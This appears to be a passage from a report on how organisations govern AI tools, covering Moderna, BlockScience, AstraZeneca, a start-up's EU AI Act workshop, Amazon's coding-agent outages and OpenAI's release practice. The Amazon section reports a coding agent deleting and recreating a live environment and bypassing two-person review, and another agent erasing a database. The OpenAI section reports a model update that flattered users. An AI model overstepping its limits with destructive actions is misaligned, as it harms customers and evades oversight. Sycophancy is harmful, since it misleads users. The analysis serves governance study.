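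But the central team already could not keep up. Employees' first 1,000 ideas would have taken it a decade to work through, and it could not have known which were worth pursuing. It would also have needed Quist, or someone like him, to judge whether DoseID was reading the trial data correctly. Challamel argues that people accept change more readily when they have a say in it. Employees might also put less effort into assistants that head office was going to take away.

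Full central ownership is hard to justify because it would take so much work. Suppose each assistant needs a proper check every quarter, and each check takes half a day. Checking 1,400 assistants would take 2,800 working days a year, or about 13 full-time staff, and most of that time would go to assistants like CatGPT. Checking only the two dozen that Challamel expected to become critical would take 48 days, less than a quarter of one person's working year.

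The expense assistants also suggest that the missing oversight may not need to be central. The travel and expense team is outside head office's AI department, but it writes the policy and knows when it changes. Making each department responsible for the assistants that explain its own rules would fix the duplicates without making the AI team look after 1,400 tools. DoseID needs more oversight than that, because the scientists who benefit from a faster answer should not be the only people checking it.

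### What Moderna has done since

Moderna let its staff keep building assistants, and by June 2025 it had more than 3,000 custom ones, according to UNLEASH's *Why Moderna merged HR and IT* (2025). It had also created a single entry point called Ask HR, which sends each question to a specialised assistant for performance, careers or benefits. JPMorgan's private bank had solved the same problem in a similar way with Coach. Franklin told UNLEASH that recurring questions help the company spot policies that need improving, so use of the assistants can now lead to changes in the policies they explain.

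*AI at Moderna*, a profile by the market research firm Emerj, reports that any assistant involved in clinical trial design must pass an internal review. That would answer part of Bancel's question about DoseID, but Emerj gives no source. Emerj also describes Moderna's governance as built in from the start. This is true of the data protection that came with ChatGPT Enterprise, but the matrix was introduced ten months after the first accounts. Moderna does not seem to have announced whether it took central ownership of any assistants or told regulators about DoseID.

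Job cuts have made the question of who looks after the assistants more pressing. In July 2025 Moderna (2025) announced that it would cut its workforce by about 10 per cent, to under 5,000, because of its costs and business conditions. If the people who left had built a proportionate share of the 3,000 assistants, about 300 assistants lost their creator. Some of these were no doubt harmless tools for making images, but a list of owners would help identify the ones that were not.

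There is still little evidence on whether the assistants do good work. Moderna has published plenty of figures on use, but the only error rate in the case study comes from the benefits test, and the time saved by DoseID is its creator's estimate. Bojinov praised Moderna in the MIT Sloan Career Development Office's *Operationalizing Artificial Intelligence at Scale Within the Fortune 500*, but he argued that companies should test internal AI tools with controlled experiments, and that those that don't are "operating on anecdotes, not evidence". To test DoseID, Moderna could start with finished trials, giving the assistant only the data that scientists had when they chose each dose and checking its advice against the later results.

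OpenAI's retirement of custom GPTs may now force Moderna to decide who owns its assistants. If the change affects Moderna, somebody will have to rebuild each assistant the company wants to keep. The four expense assistants, if they still exist, will need either four volunteers or one expense team to rebuild them.

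## Rules worked out while a tool is being built

Moderna graded its assistants after employees had built hundreds of them. Other organisations work out rules earlier, while developers are still building a tool and can change the software as well as tell people how to use it. Researchers have studied this at an engineering firm, a drug company, a large group of consumer businesses and a start-up. All the researchers had ties to the organisation they studied, which got them into meetings that outsiders rarely see but also gave them reasons to report on it favourably.

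### BlockScience and its chatbot

BlockScience, an engineering firm whose staff mostly work together online, had put its internal documents into a searchable database. Kelsie Nabben, a social scientist who did contract work there, admitted to the project's leader, Orion Reed, that she found it easier to ask a colleague than to use the database, and she suggested a chatbot. Two days later a chatbot appeared in Slack, the firm's messaging app, though it could not yet answer questions.

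*AI as a constituted system* (Nabben, 2024) describes what happened next. The study is an ethnography, in which a researcher takes part in a group's daily life and records what people do and say. Nabben joined calls, followed Slack conversations, interviewed colleagues and questioned the chatbot, which the team named KMS-GPT. This method is good at showing how people arrive at a rule, because the researcher hears passing remarks that people wouldn't think to mention in a survey.

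KMS-GPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. When someone asked a question, the software searched the firm's documents for related passages and gave them to the model along with the question. The choice of documents therefore largely determined which secrets the chatbot could reveal.

The chief operating officer, Nick Hirannet, noticed this risk while colleagues were still enjoying the new tool. He asked what data the team had fed into it and whether using it might breach confidentiality agreements. The builders had used published writing, open code, shareable recordings of meetings, files unrelated to client projects, and Slack channels that everyone at the firm could read. They had left out confidential and client material.

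The Operations Council then wanted a policy on language models and suggested using KMS-GPT to draft it. Staff instead used ordinary ChatGPT for the outline and adapted the result. A member of the operations team posted the draft in Slack with a list of open questions, such as whether people had to cite ChatGPT in internal messages and whether code needed different rules from text. One colleague wanted citations to identify the version of the model.

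The policy settled the first question with a compromise. Staff must cite a language model when they publish its output, but inside the firm they need to disclose its use only if that use is not clear. They must also keep sensitive information out and review all output before sharing it. During the experiment, nobody could use KMS-GPT for client projects or published material. The concern about citation also changed the chatbot, which began listing up to five sources for each answer.

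Nabben describes more negotiation than open conflict. People raised concerns in Slack or at meetings, and the builders changed the data or the software. The technical team met weekly and the wider team monthly. If an employee misused the chatbot, the Operations Council would respond, write a report and call a review meeting if necessary. If the chatbot itself caused a problem, the technical team could restrict its data, change the server settings or switch it off.

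Some problems with KMS-GPT appeared only once people were using it. It could search the Slack channels where it posted, so its answers became source material that it could repeat. Reed and the firm's founder, Michael Zargham, discussed letting staff mark bad answers with a coloured symbol, which would make the software less likely to retrieve them.

BlockScience was an easy case, though. It was small, and its staff could question the builders directly. The people using the tool could help change its rules, as Ostrom recommended, and nobody outside relied on its answers, so there were no customers whose interests they might overlook. Nabben expects accountability to be much harder to arrange when several organisations share a tool.

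BlockScience has since designed software for that situation, called Knowledge Organisation Infrastructure, which lets organisations share knowledge while each sets its own rules. In *Building the Loop*, Rennie, Nabben and colleagues (2026) explain how they used it to apply an outside rule, university ethics committees' requirement that researchers obtain consent. When a member of an online community marks a message with a telescope symbol, a bot privately asks the message's author for permission to use it in research, and stores it only if the author agrees.

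One contributor agreed and soon changed their mind. The software deleted the message from the researcher's notes, left the original in Slack, and kept a record of the deletion. An ethics committee can require that people be able to withdraw, but somebody building the software has to decide what happens to each copy.

### AstraZeneca's principles and its separate businesses

AstraZeneca, a drug company with about 76,000 employees at the time, started from principles rather than a tool. In November 2020 its board announced that the company's AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". Each business area had to follow these principles but could develop its own governance.

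The company also wrote a compliance document and an online playbook, set up a board to review high-risk uses, and offered staff an internal advice service. In late 2021 it paid an outside firm to audit how well the business was following the principles. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi watched the company prepare for the audit and go through it over 12 months. They joined weekly meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

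The audit took place about a year before ChatGPT was released, so it covered older kinds of AI, such as software that analyses medical images. The problems it exposed had more to do with the company than with the technology.

People at AstraZeneca could not agree on what counted as AI. The internal audit department worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used for years. "We are not doing any AI projects", one manager objected, describing the work as large-scale analytics. The company stopped looking for a precise definition and listed examples instead. The rules covered an automated test that helps assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data.

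The examples helped staff classify a particular system but did not give the company a complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business to choose which projects to examine in depth.

Departments also understood risk differently. Research staff, many of whom work with patients or their data, thought about patient harm and privacy breaches, while commercial staff thought about money and contracts. AstraZeneca sorted systems into low, medium and high risk, but departments can't easily share such a scale if one takes "high" to mean an injured patient and another takes it to mean a lost contract.

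The research departments often built their own systems and had a central office to manage their data. The sales departments had no such office, and their staff typically used analytics software as a tool for other work. An auditor could ask the builders of an in-house system how they had collected and cleaned its training data, but the user of an outside system might not know. One employee had tried to get the data from an external partner and failed. Mökander and Floridi argue that a company must hold bought and in-house systems to the same requirements, or managers may outsource risky projects.

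AstraZeneca spent more than six months writing its principles and another year spreading them through the business. People in some parts of the company still had not heard of the compliance document during the audit.

The auditors dealt with this variety by asking open questions instead of using a yes-or-no checklist. For example, they asked what evidence could show that a system was fair, and followed up on the reply. In a companion article, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), three of whom worked at AstraZeneca, distinguish *compliance assurance* from *risk assurance*. Compliance assurance compares what a department does with a law or regulation, while risk assurance examines how the department finds and manages its risks. Laws differ between countries, so one compliance test may not suit a whole multinational, but every department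 can explain how it handles risk.

AstraZeneca has since tried to make its reviews faster. Its chief data officer, Brian Dummann, said in CDO Magazine's *Inside AstraZeneca's AI Strategy* (2025) that the company was combining separate privacy, security and AI reviews into one assessment that would show where more review was needed. Employees would make more decisions themselves, while experts concentrated on high-risk uses. Dummann gave no figures for how well this worked.

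### A charter for more than fifty businesses

A more recent study found similar problems in an even more decentralised organisation. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) assessed AI governance at a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. They do not name the company, but five of the nine authors worked at LVMH, the luxury goods group. The assessment ran from June 2024 to May 2025 and covered systems the group had developed itself, such as those for recommending products and forecasting sales.

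The group had a charter on responsible AI that formally applied to every unit, but the group was still developing a way to check whether units followed it. The influence of such guidance depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone in the unit championed it. Some teams measured fairness when they evaluated a model, while others looked only at performance. Teams had tools for measuring fairness but often did not know which measure suited their project.

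Jafari Meimandi and colleagues argue that central boards that review every risky project become bottlenecks. If 50 units each submitted two projects a month to a board that could review 40, for instance, the queue would grow by 60 projects every month. They also found that a set of tools from which each team could choose the relevant parts seemed to suit local needs better than a uniform checklist.

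The alternatives they describe, self-assessment and review by colleagues on other teams, were still new and had no common standard. Teams often had no single person or body to refer a high-risk project to, and a unit might deal with an incident without telling the others.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues therefore propose central minimum standards, shared tools and advice, and local responsibility for applying them. This is a sensible response to what they saw. However, they relied on interviews and documents, had no access to code, and did not test whether peer review catches more faults than a board.

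### Ninety minutes with the AI Act

A start-up still has to turn general requirements into work for particular people, even though it doesn't have 50 business units to coordinate. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed an unnamed company with about ten people in development and related jobs. It makes AI software that supports training and work in industry. Its products are not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leaders decided to prepare in case future ones were.

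The company already had a certificate for the way it managed AI. This showed that it had policies and procedures, but did not tell a developer what a particular product had to record or explain. Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer as well as a researcher, had been doing most of that translation alone. The new process had five steps:

1. Before the workshop, Jarvers drew 14 requirements from the Act, building on earlier work with legal scholars, and adapted them to the company with its chief technology officer.
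2. At the workshop, in November 2025, Jarvers presented the requirements to seven developers and a product owner.
3. Three small groups wrote down what the company already did about each requirement, what the product needed, and what they could do next.
4. Everyone then placed the proposals on a chart according to how much good they would do and how much effort they would take.
5. Afterwards, the two researchers refined the proposals, agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer, and entered the tasks in the software that developers used for their other work.

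The workshop lasted 90 minutes, the most time the company's leaders would pay for. It took place during a planning session that had already brought remote staff to headquarters. The researchers then followed three of the resulting tasks for eight weeks.

| Requirement | What the company did | Working time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs of what the system does | Installed software that records each step the AI takes | About 32 hours | Partly met |
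| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Checked the chatbot's name, icon and opening message | About 2 hours | Judged already met |
| Document how the system works | Drew diagrams of its parts after interviewing three developers | About 8 hours | Partly met |

The developers wanted the logs anyway, because customers had often described errors incompletely and the logs let an engineer trace what had gone wrong. But the developers considered the benefit of the diagrams beyond compliance "negligible". The EU had also not yet published the simplified documentation form it had promised small companies, so the start-up risked having to redo the work.

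The workshop changed how some participants saw the law. One wrote that it was interesting to treat requirements as a basis for improving the product "instead of being annoyed by them". This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because participants put their names on the survey and a colleague with a stake in the answers had run the workshop. Another participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing".

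The workshop did not give the company more time or people. Afterwards, seven of the eight participants agreed that AI governance competed with product improvements for limited time and resources. The workshop took 12 hours of their time, and the first three tasks took 42 more. When the logging software was hard to install, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer's deadline was near. Jarvers also kept final responsibility for compliance, and someone with legal knowledge still had to interpret the Act.

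### Who decides that a rule has been met

The Act requires certain systems to keep logs, but developers decide which software to install and what each entry contains. AstraZeneca's board called for fairness, and its project teams had to work out what evidence would show it. In both cases, people outside the project set the aim and the builders decide what counts as meeting it. This uses the local knowledge Hayek described, since a lawyer in Brussels cannot know that one logging tool would also help a small firm answer customers' complaints.

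Working out rules during development also lets builders judge their own work. The start-up's staff took two hours to conclude that their chatbot already told people enough. They may well have been right, but nobody from outside checked. The staff also listed technical documentation and formal risk management among the tasks that took the most effort and did the least good, though these are the requirements that would help an outsider find a fault the builders had missed. If developers chose which rules to take seriously, they might neglect the ones meant to check their work.

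Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside oversight needs evidence. They did not present the workshop as proof of compliance and left formal product assessments for separate treatment. They argue that a team should learn how documentation could help it improve the system, because people do a required task better when they understand its purpose. This may produce better documents, but people outside the team still have to read them.

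An external auditor is one such reader, and Mökander and Floridi argue that outsiders can counter internal reviewers' tendency to find what they expect. But AstraZeneca's audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, or nearly four people working full-time. The start-up could hardly manage that. The auditors also tested no AI systems, so they could judge whether AstraZeneca's procedures were sound but not how its systems affected patients.

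Smaller organisations can at least separate the people who build a tool from those who question it. At BlockScience, the chief operating officer asked about confidential data and the Operations Council dealt with misuse, though the builders still judged how well the chatbot worked. A larger organisation can ask another unit to review a project. Those reviewers would understand the work and have no deadline that depends on their answer, but they might be lenient with colleagues who will later review them.

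Self-assessment can still uncover faults. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report that the start-up's new logs identify the customer's organisation but not the person who checked the AI's output. The Act requires logs for certain high-risk systems to identify that person. Recording individuals would mean redesigning part of the software and might conflict with their privacy. The company risked little by admitting this, because its products were not high-risk and the requirement did not yet bind it. A company that faced a fine for the same gap would have more reason to decide that its logs were good enough.

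## Amazon: coding agents, outages and the checks added afterwards

The start-up in the AI Act workshop noticed the gap in its logs before it caused any harm, but companies often find such gaps only after something fails. Amazon tightened the rules for its engineers after failures in December 2025 and March 2026, at least two of which involved AI tools. The company and the Financial Times disagree about how far AI was responsible and whether one of the resulting rules exists.

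### A tool chosen by management

In July 2025 Amazon released Kiro, a coding agent that writes software from plain-English instructions and can also change running systems. That November two senior vice-presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, named Kiro the recommended tool for Amazon's engineers in a memo that Reuters described in *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). They added that Amazon did not plan to support any more AI coding tools from other companies. A month earlier, Amazon had marked OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use" after an assessment of about six months.

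Leaders also set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Most imposed rules limit what people may do with a tool, but this one pushed them to use it. Amazon asked engineers for feedback on Kiro but had not left them to try several products and choose one. A usage target also gives people a reason to hand an agent jobs they would otherwise do themselves, though that does not show that the target led to any particular failure.

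### Thirteen hours in December

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power and software to other businesses. In mid-December 2025, its engineers let the coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings the software runs on. The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Most other accounts rely on the newspaper's report, published in February 2026.

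Amazon replied that the event was "extremely limited" and had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. It said no customer had inquired about the interruption. The company blamed a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that determines what an account may do, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted.

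The two accounts disagree mainly about whether Kiro or the engineer's access caused the outage. Amazon told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", which concedes that they were. It also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". So an engineer with too much access was using Kiro when the service went down.

Less is known about a second incident, which the Financial Times linked to another Amazon coding assistant, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

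### How an agent gets past a two-person check

Software companies commonly require a second engineer to approve a change before it reaches *production*, the live systems that customers use. Amazon normally does too, but the engineers in these two incidents did not need a second person's approval, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and given them that person's permissions.

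An invented example shows how this can defeat the check. An engineer's account has permission to change live systems directly, so that she can deal with emergencies at night. She asks an agent to fix a fault, and the agent, working through her account, issues a command to delete the faulty environment and build a new one. The access software confirms that her account may delete the environment and carries out the command. The second engineer never sees it, because the company requires a second approval only for changes that go through the normal review process, and this one does not.

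Her access became more dangerous once she had an agent. People can hold the right to delete a live system for years without using it, because they know how much depends on it. An agent may try any step the account allows, and it can finish before anyone has time to object.

Kiro asks for authorisation before each action by default, though users can change which actions need it. Even with the default setting, the engineer using Kiro is the only person checking its work, whereas when two people work on a change, one writes it and the other reviews it.

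After the December incident, AWS introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" and staff training. The phrase could mean that a colleague reviews each change to a live system, or only who gets access to it. The second would not stop an agent whose user was authorised to access the system. Another remedy is to give the agent its own account, which might let it read settings and propose changes but not delete anything. The six cyber security agencies that wrote about AI agents in 2026 recommended narrow access of this kind from the start.

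Peer review also requires a colleague to do the reviewing. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Anthropic's Claude Code. A small set-up mistake on a new laptop led the software to treat the live site as safe to delete, and it erased a database holding years of course material. AWS support helped him restore it. Grigorev wrote that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent both make and execute the changes. For someone working alone, tighter permissions would be more useful than a rule requiring peer review.

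### Four outages in a week

Few people besides AWS customers would have noticed the loss of Cost Explorer, but the failures of March 2026 were on Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in a single week. In one of them, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. More than 22,000 users reported a problem to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon attributed that outage to "a software code deployment".

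Treadwell, who had co-signed the Kiro memo, went through the failures at the weekly retail technology meeting on 10 March. A briefing note for the meeting reportedly listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" that went back to the third quarter of 2025. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", a phrase quoted in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, perhaps because it was wrong or perhaps because it was embarrassing.

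Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one engineer's error spread further than it should have.

These statements do not directly contradict the briefing note. An engineer who types in a change that a chatbot suggested has made an AI-assisted change with no AI-written code. Amazon was also referring to outages over about a week, while the note described a trend over several months. There could have been other cases before that week, though the one case in it does not prove there were any.

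JPMorgan's specialists caught outdated documents like this one during a pilot, but Amazon's old page caused damage on a live system. Such a page may do no harm for years because the people who know the system ignore it, until an AI tool relays its contents to someone who doesn't know to ignore them.

### The approval rule that Amazon denies

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder repeated this as fact, and so did *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary by Jon Iwry of the Wharton School. But Amazon told Rogelberg that these engineers don't need this sign-off, and said publicly that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

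Amazon knows its own rules, but the newspaper had seen internal emails and briefings. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped or narrowed, or Amazon may have tightened approval for its most important systems without mentioning AI in the rule.

Reports of a 90-day "code safety reset" fit the second explanation. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that the reset covered 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers, and that engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the measures as temporary "controlled friction" while the company worked on longer-term safeguards. If the two reviews applied to every change, an engineer using AI on the checkout system would need extra approval, and Amazon could still truthfully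 say it had no approval rule for AI. This is an inference, and both articles are based on leaked documents.

| Change | When | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for production access at AWS | After December 2025 | Amazon confirms it |
| Updated internal guidance after the wiki mistake | March 2026 | Amazon confirms it |
| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | March 2026 | Reported from internal emails and briefings; Amazon denies it |
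| Two reviews and written records for 335 retail systems, for 90 days | March 2026 | Reported from internal documents; Amazon's statement on the outages does not mention it |

A rule tied to important systems would be easier to enforce than one tied to AI. Under the reported sign-off rule, the engineer who took the bad advice would have had to recognise that reading an AI tool's answer made the change "AI-assisted", whereas the reset depends only on whether the system is on the list. The reset is a risk tier that Amazon's managers drew up, or at least used, after the damage.

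Keeping the extra review would also take a lot of staff time. Suppose engineers make 20 changes a week to each of the 335 systems, and each extra review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 3,350 hours a week, the full-time work of about 84 engineers, and coding agents increase the number of changes. Much of that work would fall to experienced staff, who already spend time repairing AI output. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30 per cent of senior developers said that such repairs took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17 per cent of juniors.

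A second reviewer helps only if they read the code. One anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". If that is common, two people could approve a change without reading it, each assuming that the other had.

The articles about the reset were published when it began, so they don't show whether it worked. A later fall in outages would be only weak evidence that it did, because Amazon acted after an unusually bad week. An ordinary three months would look like an improvement even if the reviews had caught nothing.

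### From an incident to a rule

Amazon's usual way of learning from failures is much older than Kiro. It calls the process *Correction of Error*, and says it has used it for more than two decades. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* sets out the steps:

1. Engineers end the harm to customers before they start the review.
2. They record how many customers the incident affected and how badly.
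3. They write a timeline that starts with the first trigger, such as a faulty deployment, and not when the team heard about it. They have to explain any gap of more than 10 to 15 minutes.
4. They ask how they could have detected, diagnosed and repaired the fault in half the time.
5. They ask why the problem happened, then why that cause arose, and so on, usually about five times.
6. They agree on actions, each with a priority, a person responsible and a due date. A review produces six to eight on average.

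Without the last step, this process would amount to people promising to be more careful. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* recommends adding lessons to developer guides and pre-deployment checklists, so that they reach teams that had no part in the incident. It also says that a near miss can count as an incident, which allows a team to learn before any customer suffers.

Reviewers are supposed to look for the causes of a failure rather than someone to blame. AWS reasons that the person who knows most about a failure often has the most to lose from the review, and will speak openly only if the company rewards disclosure. Samsung took the opposite approach in 2023, when it threatened to dismiss staff who broke its chatbot rules.

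AWS also tells reviewers who find "human error" to ask why the error was possible. By that standard, "user error", Amazon's public explanation for the December incident, is incomplete. Its engineers evidently went further in private, because peer review is a response to finding that one person could act alone.

Each possible answer calls for a different rule. The table applies the method to the December incident, using facts from Amazon and the Financial Times. All the suggested rules except peer review are illustrations.

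| Answer the reviewers accept | Rule that would follow |
|---|---|
| The engineer's role allowed too much | Check and narrow everyone's permissions |
| One person could change a live system alone | Require peer review |
| The agent had the same permissions as its user | Give agents separate, weaker accounts |
| The agent chose deletion over a smaller repair | Require a person to approve every deletion |
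| Managers wanted 80 per cent weekly use | Drop the target, or exempt live systems |

A company can pick more than one row, but it is unlikely to adopt a rule for a cause it has rejected. Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer the first two, because it sells Kiro to other companies. Executives who promoted a tool would also find it awkward to conclude that their own target was part of the problem. The unnamed employees who spoke to the newspaper may have had grievances too. An outside investigator with access to the internal review could settle much of this, but no regulator seems to have required an outside investigation.

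### What the reviews can miss

Some engineers object to the method itself. Surfing Complexity's *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025), a post on a blog about software failures, argues that large systems are full of defects that never cause an outage, so finding a defect afterwards does not explain why this outage happened. The explanation has to cover how the defect combined with everything else that was going on. The wiki mistake fits this description. The page was old, the AI tool relied on it, the engineer trusted the tool, and the system let the error spread, so correcting the page would remove only one of four causes.

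The same post warns that new constraints can make matters worse, because people under pressure find ways around them that are sometimes more dangerous than the original practice. An engineer who has to wait two days for a second review might bundle ten small changes into one large one, which is harder to check and undo. The post recommends studying how people normally get the work done, including on days when nothing breaks.

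Even a perfect review after a failure comes too late for the people already harmed. The December outage did little harm, if Amazon is right that no customer even asked about Cost Explorer. The March outage did more harm to the customers who could not check out, and presumably to the independent sellers who lost orders. None of them had agreed to be part of Amazon's learning process. The main confirmed rule introduced after December did not obviously help in March either. It governed access at AWS, while the retail site ran on separate infrastructure, and a colleague checking permissions would not have noticed an old wiki page.

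Iwry draws the opposite lesson from the outages, that companies should govern agents "proactively". Wharton's commentary recommends measures including senior review of changes to critical systems, simulated failures before launch, and making agents cite up-to-date sources. The case for writing such rules beforehand is strong for the December incident, because Amazon already had a two-person rule for people and could have extended it to agents before the incident. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

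It is weaker for the wiki mistake. Somebody could have predicted that an AI tool would eventually repeat an outdated page, but not which page or which engineer would act on it. A requirement to cite sources might have let the engineer spot an old date. Checking every internal page before launch would have been a very large job for a company of Amazon's size, and the pages would soon have started going out of date again.

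### Targets that Amazon had to rethink

As Amazon pushed for more AI use, employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb Kirorank, an unofficial internal leaderboard that ranked people by how much AI they used. Amazon scrapped the leaderboard in May 2026 because of concerns about wasted computing costs, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

The restriction on outside tools did not last either. Engineers had needed formal approval to use Claude Code on live products, and many objected, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. Some had the job of promoting Claude Code to AWS customers, and one pointed out that customers would ask why they should trust a tool Amazon had not approved for itself. About half a year after the November memo, Amazon allowed both Claude Code and Codex if they ran through its own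 cloud service, Bedrock. Amazon said that 83 per cent of its engineers were using Kiro, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

In October 2026 senior engineers revised the guideline that describes what Amazon expects of a software developer. Terkowitz (2026) told staff in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that they had decided not to define good practice with AI, because any definition would probably look "antiquated" within a year. The guideline concentrates instead on results for customers, the business and the team. That makes sense for most programming, but Terkowitz concedes that results arrive late, and on a checkout system a bad result may be an outage. Live systems therefore still need checks that specify what engineers must do beforehand.

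Terkowitz also called counts of AI use and lines of code "deeply flawed", and warned that they could do harm if used as targets. Terkowitz said that engineers who find that AI does not help with their work should document why and tell their colleagues and manager, since this is "a finding, not a failing". Managers could learn from such reports where AI does not help, which a usage target hides. But Amazon has kept the usage figures, and Osmonbekov reports that Terkowitz encouraged managers to look at the lowest and highest users on each team. An engineer with low usage will have to explain it to a manager, who decides whether to accept the explanation.

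## Releasing AI models: learning from users or testing first

Amazon could narrow its engineers' permissions after an outage because the engineers worked for Amazon. A company that releases an AI model to the public has much less control after release, since it cannot train its users or call them to a meeting, and there may be hundreds of millions of them. It has to decide how much to find out before releasing the model and how much to learn once people are using it.

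### Release in steps

OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*. It releases a model, watches how people use it, adjusts the model or its safeguards, and applies the lessons to the next, more capable one. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected AI to become as capable as people in a sudden jump. On that view, it made sense to treat each system with far more caution than its abilities seemed to call for, which OpenAI gives as the reason it at first held back GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and so concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

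OpenAI argues that real use reveals threats and misuse that it could not predict from theory. Gradual releases also give society time to adapt to each step, and people get the benefits sooner. This approach is emergent governance, but it is not decentralised, because OpenAI decides what to change.

The argument depends on the next model failing in much the same ways as the current one. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepts that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits. It might then test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model developed.

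Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, which looks more like an early case of iterative deployment than an alternative to it. Brundage also objected that the company's statement favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That puts the burden of proof on those who want caution, as permissionless innovation does.

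A more common objection is that the public becomes the test group. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 50,000 people would probably turn up no cases, but if all 500 million got the faulty model, it would harm 5,000 of them. Wide release is a good way to discover a fault this rare, but it also does the most damage. Chatbot users may know that chatbots make mistakes, but few would think they were taking part in a safety test.

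### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. A week later, the company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that besides flattering people, the new version fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and confirmed their doubts.

The fault came partly from training on user feedback. OpenAI trains its models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes answers, several measures called reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone,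 together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

The company had tested the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check before release | What it showed | What OpenAI promised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results, but no release test measured sycophancy | Add tests for sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | Give such judgements more weight, even against good figures |
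| Safety tests | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users | Let problems such as deception, unreliability and personality block a release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Improve these trials, and sometimes add an earlier stage for volunteers who want to give direct feedback |

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable figures. It went with the figures, and later called this "the wrong call".

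The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal data had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that two days of use exposed a fault that four kinds of test had missed or failed to stop. OpenAI also learned from use how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. This fits Schneider and colleagues' claim that the scope of governance depends on use, since OpenAI could hardly have written tests for a habit it had not noticed.

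OpenAI had already consulted users twice before the release, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and through the trial, and both times it learned mainly that people liked the model. A trial ten times as large would have shown the same thing. User feedback is better for detecting that a chatbot gets dates wrong than that it tells people what they want to hear. Somebody needed to ask whether the answers that pleased people were good for them, and the expert testers came closest to doing that.

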